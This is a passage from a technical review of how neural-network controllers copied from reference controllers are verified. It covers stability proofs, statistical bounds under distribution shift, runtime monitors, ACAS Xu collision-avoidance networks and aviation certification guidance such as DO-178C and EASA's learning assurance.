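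Engineers can also build the transfer between plants into the controller instead of checking an existing network. In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) train one network to identify which states of two plants correspond, and another to translate each action for the first plant into an action for the second. If certain conditions hold, the two plants' outputs always stay within a fixed distance of each other, whatever controller runs the first plant.

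When a one-state plant's growth factor changes from 1.2 to 1.4, the translation subtracts 0.2x from the original action. The new plant then moves exactly as the original did, as long as the actuator is strong enough. The method does not need equations for either plant, but it does need a simulator of both and limits on how steeply they respond, so it helps with shifts that engineers can already simulate.

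### Proving stability without a reference

A network can also be certified without comparing it to a reference controller. In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) contrast two kinds of proof. One compares the network with a robust optimisation-based controller, as Schwan and colleagues did. For the other, which they develop, they search directly for a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that is lowest at the target and decreases at every step, so the plant must settle there.

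For the one-state plant, x² is such a function. If the network's output is exactly −0.7x and there is no disturbance, each step multiplies x² by (a − 0.7)². At a = 1.6 this factor is 0.81, so x² shrinks and the plant settles. The argument uses only the network and the plant, so it doesn't depend on how the network's weights were obtained.

For larger networks, a computer has to search for the Lyapunov function, which is made from polynomials in the state and the neurons' outputs. The method requires polynomial equations for the plant, and it can describe a ReLU neuron exactly with three polynomial conditions: the output y is at least zero, y is at least the neuron's weighted sum s, and y(y − s) = 0. The search may fail even if the loop is stable, because deciding stability is computationally hard in general, even for a network with a single neuron.

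A proof that covers only a region around the target needs an extra check. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, show why with the loop x′ = 2x, which is unstable. The function (x² − 4)²/5 decreases at every step between −0.5 and 0.5 even so. It is 3.20 at the target, 3.10 at x = 0.25 and 2.81 at x = 0.5, because it peaks at the target and falls as the plant moves away. Engineers must therefore also find a level of the function that encloses the target within the region. A plant that starts inside the enclosed set cannot leave it, so if the set contains only permitted states, the proof also shows that the plant stays within its limits.

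Direct proofs avoid the MPC controller's equations, which made the exact error calculations slow. They also don't require the reference to be safe. However, they do not show that the network performs as well as the reference. The formulation by Detailleur and colleagues also assumes one fixed plant and no disturbance. After a parameter shift, engineers must rerun the calculation with the plant's new equations. A stability proof for the one-state plant at a = 1.6 would not show that a disturbance of 0.4 could push the deviation to 4.0.

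### Statistical bounds for a limited shift

Test results can still limit the failure rate in service if the shift itself is limited. Suppose that no condition is more than r times as frequent in service as it was in testing. If condition c has frequency p(c) in testing, and the network fails in it with probability f(c), then

failure probability in service ≤ Σ r p(c) f(c) = r × failure probability in testing

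With r = 10, a failure probability of 1% in testing becomes at most 10% in service. It reaches 10% if the shift makes the conditions in which the network fails ten times as likely. To keep the failure probability in service at or below 1%, engineers would have to show 0.1% in testing, which takes about ten times as many failure-free runs as showing 1%.

Testing gives no bound for conditions that never occurred in it, because no finite r covers them. For the reactor that Hertneck and colleagues simulated, even slightly weaker cooling is an untested condition. If engineers expect 2% of operation to be in untested conditions, they have to assume that all of that 2% could fail, which raises the bound from 10% to 12%.

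Conformal prediction uses test runs to set an error limit instead of checking one chosen beforehand. Engineers might record the largest approximation error in each of 999 runs and take the tenth largest of these errors as the limit. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 1%. This requires no assumption about the network or the plant. But the 1% is an average over possible sets of test runs, and an unlucky set can give a limit that new runs exceed more often.

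If conditions can be up to ten times as frequent in service as in testing, the engineers need a limit that at most 0.1% of test runs exceed. With 999 runs, that limit is the largest error they recorded. If the factor is larger than ten, they need more runs. If they know how much each condition's frequency has changed, they can instead weight the runs accordingly, which usually produces a tighter limit. Both methods limit only the approximation error, so they miss any failure that occurs while the network and the reference agree.

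Wasserstein bounds can cover conditions that are new but close to tested ones. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If every tested plant had a growth factor of 1.2 and every plant in service has 1.25, the distance is 0.05. The frequency ratio is infinite, because nobody tested a plant at 1.25. If a measure of harm changes by at most L per unit change in the condition, its average can rise by at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

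Averages can hide a serious shift here too. A distance of 0.05 could also mean that three quarters of the plants are unchanged and one quarter have shifted by 0.2, to a growth factor of 1.4. Under the network, the largest deviation is 1.0 at a growth factor of 1.25 but 1.5 at 1.4, where the tank fails. Engineers also have to know L in conditions they have not tested. For the one-state plant, the rate at which the largest deviation rises with a is 1.8 at a = 1.2 and 5 at a = 1.4, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1.7. A value of L measured near the tested plant would therefore be too small.

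### How anyone knows the size of the shift

Test data alone cannot determine r or the Wasserstein distance, since both also depend on service conditions. Service records help with common conditions but provide little information about rare ones. Suppose a dangerous gust occurred in one test run in 10,000, and engineers find none in 1,000 recorded service runs. They can conclude with 99% confidence only that such gusts occur in fewer than 0.46% of service runs, so the gusts could still be almost 46 times as frequent as in testing.

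Physical limits often give firmer bounds on how far conditions can shift. A manufacturer can state a spring's tolerance, an operator can weigh the load, and a maintenance rule can require a new bearing before friction doubles. Engineers can then vary the parameters over those ranges in testing and treat anything outside them as a reason to stop. They still have to check that people follow the rules and that they haven't left out an important parameter.

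### Detecting a shift in operation

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares each state with the training data and raises an alarm if the state is too far from all of it. It can catch new states, but it may miss a parameter shift that leaves the states looking normal. If the growth factor rises to 1.4 and there is no disturbance, a run from x = 0.9 passes through 0.63, 0.44 and 0.31. These states are all inside the tested range, so the monitor has nothing to detect, even though the plant has lost two fifths of its error margin.

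When a disturbance does reveal the problem, there may be little time left to respond. In the earlier run with a growth factor of 1.6 and a steady disturbance of 0.4, the deviation leaves the tested range at the third step and sets off the input monitor, one step before the tank fails.

Comparing the plant's predicted and measured responses is a better test for a parameter shift. At each step, the monitor calculates 1.2x + u and subtracts it from the next measured deviation, which leaves (a − 1.2)x + w. On the original plant, the difference is just the disturbance w, so an alarm threshold of 0.4 never gives a false alarm. In the run above, the difference is 0.58 at the second step, and the alarm comes one step earlier than the input monitor's.

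The same threshold misses the shift if the disturbance is small. At x = 0.5 with no disturbance, the difference is 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch this case, but any gust above 0.15 would then set off the alarm on a healthy plant. Even a low false alarm rate can be a practical problem when checks are frequent. A monitor that runs every 50 milliseconds makes 72,000 checks an hour, so a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 checks means about one every 83 minutes. Averaging over many steps reduces false alarms but delays real alarms.

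A correct alarm can also come too late for any controller to help. Suppose the actuator in this example can push no harder than 0.8. Against a steady disturbance of 0.4, a full push leaves a net 0.4. At a growth factor of 1.6, the deviation then shrinks only if it is below 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. The response monitor raises its alarm when the deviation is already 0.86. It could not do so earlier, because the run started at x = 0, where the growth factor has no effect. On the original plant, the actuator could have recovered from any deviation below 2, so the shift can make a previously safe switching limit unsafe.

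Safety filters, like the one on the UR5 arm, correct the network's action at every step instead of waiting for an alarm, but their protection depends on the range of plants in their model. To keep the one-state plant from exceeding 1, the filter must ensure that 1.2x + u + 0.4 is at most 1. At x = 1 it allows the network's action of −0.7, because the next state is then at most 0.9. If the growth factor is really 1.6, the same action can take the plant to 1.3. A filter designed for every factor up to 1.6 would change the action to −1.0, which requires a stronger actuator.

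### A fallback controller on a real pendulum

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which one acts. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built one for a Furuta pendulum. They trained their network, which has 128 hidden neurons, by evolutionary search in simulation, so the experiment tests the switching but provides no evidence about imitation.

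The network runs under Linux, while the monitor and the fallback run under a separate real-time operating system on the same chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides the hardware between the two, keeps a fault on the Linux side from spreading. Only the real-time side can read the sensors or drive the motor.

The researchers estimated the states from which the fallback, a simple linear controller, can bring the pendulum back upright. They approximated this region with an ellipsoid and defined an instability index that is 0 at the upright position and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. The monitor, which runs every 2 milliseconds, switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, because a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time. When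 the researchers pushed the pendulum, the monitor switched to the fallback as intended.

Over 10,000 measurements, the round trip from the real-time side to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, barely within the control loop's limit of 4. If the measurements were independent, they would show with 99% confidence only that fewer than about one step in 2,200 is late. At 250 steps a second, that could still mean a late output every nine seconds, so the monitor needs to check for them.

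Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the switch to the fallback could come too late, because one bad action from the network could carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback cannot recover. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state before allowing each action. The researchers omitted this prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was conservative, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

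The monitor would also miss a danger if the ellipsoid contained states from which the fallback cannot recover. The researchers looked for such states by simulating starts on the ellipsoid's surface while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found none, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. The mismatches that Hose and colleagues found on their cart-poles were much larger than 5%. After a shift that large, engineers would have to estimate the ellipsoid again, because the fallback controls the same changed plant as the network.

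## Aircraft collision avoidance: replacing a table with networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) when to turn away from another aircraft (the intruder). Its reference controller is a lookup table. Unlike an MPC controller, a table has a finite number of entries, so engineers can compare a network with every entry. This has made ACAS Xu one of the most popular test cases for verifying neural networks.

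### From the table to 45 networks

Once a second, the system reads seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

It then gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

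The designers computed a score for each advisory in each state with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes of an encounter. The system gives the advisory with the best score. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version 180 times smaller, which leaves out states where the scores change smoothly. It still holds 600 million scores, five for each of 120 million states, and needs over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues estimate that older flight computers could hold a version below 120 MB.

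*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, an earlier paper by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, explored compressing the table. In the 2018 work, a single 2.4 MB network with about 600,000 weights takes the seven inputs and outputs the five scores.

Small errors in the scores can change the advice, because the best two scores are often close together. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised it more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high, which raised agreement to 90–94%. Over the whole grid, the network's advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million. This disagreement rate is lower than the one for turns, presumably because most states on the grid call for no turn.

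The single network took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. Together they need under 3 MB. The 2.02% mismatch is for the single network, so it does not measure how well the 45 match the table.

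The researchers compared the 45 networks with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters:

| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump from the training data | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| After also training on the adjusted advice | 1.45 | 3.1% |

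The jump came from a penalty that stops the system from ending a turn while the aircraft are still on course to pass close together. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data so the networks would not have to learn the jump, then applied the penalty to the networks' output with a formula.

In operation, the system adjusts the table's scores, for example to keep a strong turn from ending too early. The special training penalty had widened the gap between the best score and the rest, so the same adjustments often failed to change the network's advice. A network that matches the stored table can therefore still behave differently in the complete system. The researchers' other change was to train the networks to preserve the best advisory after the adjustments.

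Most public studies of ACAS Xu networks use these early prototypes or simplified versions of them rather than a certified product. Faults in these networks do not show that any system in service is unsafe.

### Why 1.5 million encounters were not enough

Julian and colleagues tested their single network in 1.5 million simulated encounters, the same number developers had used to test the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged such testing insufficient to prove that a network has no faults. A program can inspect every entry in the table. The table uses the scores of the nearest stored state, so its advice changes only at known boundaries, whereas a network's advice can change anywhere between the stored states.

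In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) measured how often near mid-air collisions occur in batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. They ran 100 batches with the 45 networks, without sensor noise and with starting states spread evenly over the operating range. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch had 17 near mid-air collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so about 93 batches in 100 would have none.

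The random runs also gave a misleading picture of which encounters are dangerous. Among the collisions in the 150 million same-altitude encounters, the ownship's highest speed was 452 feet per second, but a targeted search found a same-altitude collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

### What Reluplex checked

Reluplex is a program that proves statements about a network's output over a region of inputs. It searches the region for an input that violates the statement. If none exists, the statement holds everywhere in the region.

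Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so there are too many on/off combinations to try them all. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. It temporarily allows violations of the neurons' on/off rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

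They tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on many:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With the intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| With the intruder near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
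| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | False for 35 of 36 networks |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Ran out of time |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous weak left turn, the network advises "clear of conflict" or another weak left | False for the one network tested |

The researchers also proved the three remaining properties, each for one network. The 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The last failure in the table was a real mismatch with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. The proofs are not strictly guaranteed because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, although the program checks that the rounding error stays small.

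None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. A network may correctly advise a turn when the intruder is ahead, but the turn may be too slow, or the system may reverse it ten seconds later. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work, and for years most research still studied single outputs. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* introduced test cases that include the aircraft's motion, and *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed another such benchmark.

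### Following an encounter to its end

Closed-loop verification follows the aircraft and the networks together. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, did this forwards from the moment the ownship detects the intruder:

1. Divide the starting states into small boxes.
2. For each box, calculate bounds on where the aircraft can be during the next second under the current advisory.
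3. Check whether the intruder could come within 500 feet.
4. Calculate bounds on the network's scores for all the states in the box, and list every advisory that could be best.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each of those advisories, until the intruder leaves sensor range.

If a box might lead to a collision, the program splits it into eight smaller boxes, which have tighter bounds, and tries again, up to two times.

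Clavière and colleagues fixed the speeds at 700 feet per second for the ownship and 600 for the intruder, with both at the same altitude and a sensor range of 8,000 feet. They divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes. After about 12 days of computing, they proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The other 9.7% are unproven but do not necessarily lead to collisions. The proven share was only about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right.

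Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They started with every position in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. For each advisory, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given that advisory. They repeated this step to search further back in time. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range, a complete path to a collision exists. If it runs out of earlier states before that, no such path exists.

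To make the number of states finite, they rounded the networks' inputs, for example to steps of 500 feet and 1.5 degrees. The search is therefore exact only for the rounded system. Whenever the search found a collision, they replayed the encounter with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the replay was safe, they made the steps smaller and searched again.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

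Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The search still usually found a collision within a minute, and the replays confirmed it. They describe four examples in detail, with speeds in feet per second:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
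|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The system turned the ownship back into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept turning right as the aircraft converged vertically, and they passed 498.5 feet apart |
| 111 | 390 | The system switched from a weak left to a strong right turn 17 seconds before the end |

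The second and third collisions would not have happened without the system. Based on the published starting states, if both aircraft had flown straight, they would have missed each other by about 4,250 feet in the second encounter. In the third, they would have been about 56,000 feet apart when they lost vertical separation. In the other two encounters, the aircraft were already on a collision course.

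Bak and Tran report no run of the table in the same encounters, so these examples do not show that the networks are worse than the table. The table might well fail in the first encounter too, since the networks learned their range from it and turned as soon as they could. In the fourth, the networks are a likelier cause. The switch came when the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the input for the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Running the table from the four published starting states would show which failures came from copying the table into networks.

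The speeds also affect how much these encounters matter in practice. Christensen and colleagues give 600 knots, about 1,013 feet per second, as the maximum ground speed in the standards for these systems. The intruder exceeds this in the first three encounters but is well below it in the fourth, at 390 feet per second. Bak and Tran took their speed limits from the ranges used in training, which go up to 1,200 feet per second.

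Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes when they restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This proof does not extend to the original networks, but developers could add the rounding to the real system, which would then behave like a large table. The proof checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Clavière and colleagues' bounds cover the whole of each second.

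### When the aircraft does not respond as modelled

In these proofs, the aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate, but a heavier aircraft might turn more slowly, or a remote pilot might take several seconds to react. To estimate the effect, suppose the ownship flies at speed v and turns at rate ω for t seconds. It then moves v(1 − cos ωt)/ω sideways from its original path. The table assumes a speed of 200 feet per second, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, and 20 seconds before the aircraft meet.

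| Change from the model | Sideways movement in 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 1,910 feet |
| Speed 20% lower | 1,530 feet |
| Turn rate 20% lower | 1,580 feet |
| Pilot reacts 5 seconds late | 1,120 feet |
| All three together | 730 feet |

The system can partly compensate, because it measures the new positions every second and can replace a weak advisory with a strong one, but it cannot advise a turn faster than 3 degrees per second. It can also account for a lower speed, because its inputs include speed, though not turn rate or reaction time. If either of those two differs from what the table's designers assumed, the table and the networks will give the same unsuitable advice.

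Bak and Tran acknowledge that a real system must cope with pilot delay, sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, but did not measure these effects. According to their review of earlier work, Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of a simplified system can include pilot delay, inexact turns and sensor uncertainty. The analysis took 227 processor hours for one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved their rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute, under ideal conditions. A system proved safe at one pair of speeds can still cause a collision at another.

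### Keeping part of the table

Engineers can find out where a network is right and keep the table for everywhere else. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) describe an early step toward this. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known advisories into clusters and used Reluplex to check whether an ACAS Xu network gives the right advisory throughout each cluster's region. They proved that it does in 125 regions. In another 52, they could rule out only particular wrong advisories. They suggested adding guards that would monitor inputs during operation and trigger a safe action when an input falls outside the proven regions.

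Damour and colleagues turned this idea into a complete hybrid controller, which Christensen and colleagues summarise. They divided the inputs into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid. For each box, they checked whether every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table. They used a fast approximate method first, then ran Reluplex and a similar program on the boxes it could not decide. The controller stores the table's entries for every box where the proof failed. In flight, it uses the table if the current input lies in one of these boxes, and otherwise it runs the network.

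The two best designs reached agreement rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and the stored parts of the table took only 162 and 39 kilobytes. Christensen and colleagues reported network sizes of about 122 and 218 MB. These sizes need checking because the first design has 50 neurons per layer, and the 45 earlier networks, also with 50 per layer, fit into less than 3 MB. The study covered only aircraft at the same altitude, with speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes with three inputs each.

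Christensen and colleagues studied a version of this design that they call a safety net. They used two open-source systems modelled on early prototypes: HCAS, which gives horizontal advice, and VCAS, which gives vertical advice. They ran the networks at every point on the table's grid and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong, but did not try to prove anything about whole boxes. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million.

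Because the table contains every case the networks have to reproduce, the researchers trained and tested them on all of it, and overfitting does no harm. Training the networks to learn only the best advisory, rather than all the scores, usually left fewer errors to store. The best networks had three to five hidden layers with roughly 50 to 100 neurons each and gave the right advisory for at least 97% of the points. Including the stored corrections, the system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than 10 times smaller for VCAS.

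The HCAS networks made errors at a larger share of points than the VCAS networks. Christensen and colleagues suspect the cause is the jump in angle between −180 and 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran blamed for their fourth collision. They propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly across that boundary.

The safety net matches the table at every grid point, but not necessarily in the states between them. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, about 9 degrees apart, and a network could give different advice halfway between two of them. Developers could prevent this by rounding every measurement to the nearest grid point, as the original table does. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the states in between without rounding.

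The same savings may not carry over to the full ACAS X systems for manned and unmanned aircraft, which have up to 10,000 times as many states as HCAS and VCAS. A safety net also keeps any errors in the table. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so its perfect agreement with the table is no evidence about any of Bak and Tran's four collisions.

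## What certification bodies ask for

A developer who has matched a network to its table or MPC controller still has to convince an aviation authority to approve it. The main software standard, DO-178C, was not written for trained networks. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, from Level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). Levels closer to A require more evidence about how people wrote and checked the program.

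### Why DO-178C fits a trained network poorly

Under DO-178C, developers write requirements for the software, refine them until a programmer can code from them, and link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. These links help them find requirements that have not been implemented and code that serves no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for. Developers then test every requirement and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

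These checks reveal little about a ReLU network. The program that runs it multiplies, adds, and checks whether each sum is positive, so a few inputs exercise all of its code. The accurate network for the one-state plant and the faulty one, with its error of 0.8 near x = 1, differ only in their weights, so they could run on the same code and get the same coverage figures. DO-178C has rules for files of parameters, but a reviewer needs to know what each value should be, and nobody can say that about a single weight.

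*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the same gap. Engineers can trace handwritten code to the functions it serves, but they cannot directly trace or readily understand a design produced by training. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the problem to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

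### Whether the reference can be the requirement

Developers who train a network to copy a controller can write a requirement such as "the network's output stays within 0.05 of the reference's" and test it at any state, which developers of image recognition cannot do. In aviation, DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, similarly lets developers express software requirements as a model, but they still need separate, higher-level requirements from which they built the model. By analogy, the reference controller can specify what the network should compute, but someone must also have written down what the reference controller is meant to do.

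For the tank, the higher-level requirement is that the deviation stays below 1.5. The reference, u = −0.7x, is one design that meets it, and the limit of 0.05 comes from that design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "derived requirement" for a requirement that arises during development and may not trace to a higher one. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 2, 2024), EASA asks developers to validate derived requirements and pass them to the safety assessment.

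That step makes the assumptions explicit. The limit of 0.05 protects the tank only for certain growth factors and disturbances, and a developer who records only the limit has no record of those conditions.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA addresses the gap in DO-178C with learning assurance, a list of objectives for the data, the training and the finished network. Issue 2 of its concept paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them, including some that act automatically under human oversight (Level 2). It leaves out advanced automation (Level 3), which would probably include a network that flies a drone without human supervision. EASA also does not yet accept networks that keep learning in service, so the weights of a network that imitates a controller must stay fixed.

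The developer defines the network's operating domain by listing the parameters that describe its operating conditions, with a range for each. One range may depend on another. For example, a heavy aircraft may be limited to lower altitudes. The network's domain can be narrower than the whole system's, for instance if the network is only allowed to operate in good weather. Specialists then review the list. EASA's examples of extra parameters, such as the brightness of a camera image, concern sensors. For a controller, the list also needs the plant's mass, friction and delays, even if the network has no input for them.

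EASA asks for **complete and representative data**. One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. This is practical for a plant with four states, but the UR5 network has 48 inputs, and splitting each input's range in just two makes about 280 trillion boxes. EASA also suggests projecting the data onto two or three dimensions to look for gaps, and accepts that most cases need extensive expert judgement.

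EASA considers data representative if developers sampled them independently and from the right distribution. Standard statistical tests can compare a sample with a known distribution. But if the developers chose the distribution from which they drew their simulated states, the sample will normally pass a test against that distribution, even if it doesn't resemble the conditions the network will meet in service.

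**Generalisation.** The developer must give a numerical bound on how much worse the network could do on new cases than on its training data. One formula that EASA quotes from statistical learning theory is

gap < √((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the permitted probability that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how varied a set of functions the network can represent. Suppose the error measure is the share of cases in which the network gives the wrong advisory. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the gap could be as large as 0.23, or 23 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks.

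It points to a simpler alternative, which is to bound the error using a large separate test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate measured on a million independent test cases is within 0.16 percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network. EASA considers the need for so many test cases a drawback, but it matters less here because the reference controller supplies the right answer for every case. Both bounds assume that cases in service come from the same distribution as those in development.

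EASA calls a trained model stable if small fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, don't change its output much, whereas control engineers use the word to mean that the closed loop settles. The exact copy −0.7x easily passes EASA's check because its output never changes by more than 0.7 times the change in its input, but at a growth factor of 1.75 the tank's deviation still grows without limit.

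To assess robustness, the developer also tests edge cases, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and inputs chosen to make the network fail. EASA considers mathematical proof promising but limited, for now, to small neighbourhoods of inputs. For small controllers, proofs can cover a wider range. Schwan and colleagues, for example, calculated a network's largest error over the whole feasible region of a power converter.

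EASA asks for performance results that cover every pair of operating parameters. The real cart-poles that Hose and colleagues used differed from their model in four parameters. Tests could cover all six pairs of those parameters without including a case where all four differ from the model.

**The target hardware.** Developers set limits on memory, maximum computing time, and how much the onboard version may differ from the trained network. They rerun the test data on the onboard version and explain any difference. They also test the network on the target computer, then within its subsystem with the sensors that feed it. These steps correspond closely to the back-to-back and HIL stages. EASA considers existing hardware guidance sufficient for FPGAs, such as the one Paluch and colleagues used to run their cart-pole network, but not for graphics processors.

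In service, the system must check that its inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution, and that its outputs stay within their performance limits. It must also provide a way to record its inputs and outputs in sequence. The operator uses these records to monitor safety, and the developer uses them to look for drift from the original assumptions. Engineers can also use them to compare the plant's predicted and measured responses afterwards, which can reveal a parameter shift that the input check missed.

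Agreement tests contribute to all of these objectives, but each leaves a gap when conditions shift:

| Objective | What agreement tests supply | What remains open after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The ranges over which developers compared the two controllers | Plant parameters nobody listed, and values outside the ranges |
| Complete, representative data | As many correctly labelled cases as the reference has time to compute | How often each condition occurs in service |
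| Generalisation | An error rate on new cases, or a proven largest error | Cases from another distribution or region |
| Stability and robustness | Limits on the network's slope and its worst error | How the changed plant responds to the same actions |
| Target hardware | A check that the on-board version still matches | Later delays and sensor faults |
| Monitoring | The reference's actions at recorded states, computed afterwards | Failures that both controllers share |

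### Provisions on surrogate models

The concept paper's short part on surrogate models comes closest to the case of a copied controller. All the general objectives apply to surrogates, with one relaxation. EASA normally prefers real-world test data, supplemented by simulated data, but a surrogate's test data may come entirely from the high-fidelity model it approximates. A network could therefore pass its test without anyone comparing its output with a physical measurement.

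Two further objectives compensate for this:

- SU-01: the developer must record the accuracy and fidelity of the reference model, to support the check on the surrogate's accuracy.
- SU-02: the developer must identify, document and reduce the additional uncertainty that the surrogate brings.

EASA expects developers to match the surrogate's accuracy to the high-fidelity model's credibility, or to compensate for the difference. It calls a learned model that replaces a physics-based one "another step away from reality", and warns that strong jumps or nonlinearities make a surrogate hard to build. If a physical model predicts braking distances to within 3 metres and a network matches that model to within 1 metre, the network's predictions are within 4 metres of the truth. Reporting only the 1 metre that the network adds would leave out the physical model's 3 metres, which SU-01 requires developers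 to include.

EASA quotes definitions from structural engineering in which verification means checking the mathematics against a reference model, and validation means checking how well a model represents measured data. By these definitions, showing that a neural network agrees with its reference controller is only verification.

It is less clear how SU-01 applies to a controller. Engineers can measure the true value of a braking distance, but the coolant flow set by a reference controller has no true value to compare it with. They can measure the error of the plant model inside an MPC reference, as Nubert and colleagues did on their robot arm. The part of the same error margin allotted to the network would then address SU-02. This is an interpretation, because EASA's examples are models of aircraft performance, structures and flight dynamics that engineers use for analysis, not controllers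 on board. The learned surrogates in a research project presented at EASA's *MODEL-SI final dissemination event* are also used for analysis. They supply aerodynamic forces to a flight simulation, along with a measure of their uncertainty.

In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. Its announcement lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 automation as the additions and mentions no change for surrogate models (EASA, 2026).

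### What is binding and what is not

None of these objectives is law. American regulations require that catastrophic failure conditions in large aircraft be extremely improbable, and European certification sets the same standard. DO-178C is an industry standard that the FAA and EASA both accept as one way to show that software complies. EASA's concept paper has less authority than DO-178C. The agency describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, though the agency may refer to those objectives in individual certification projects.

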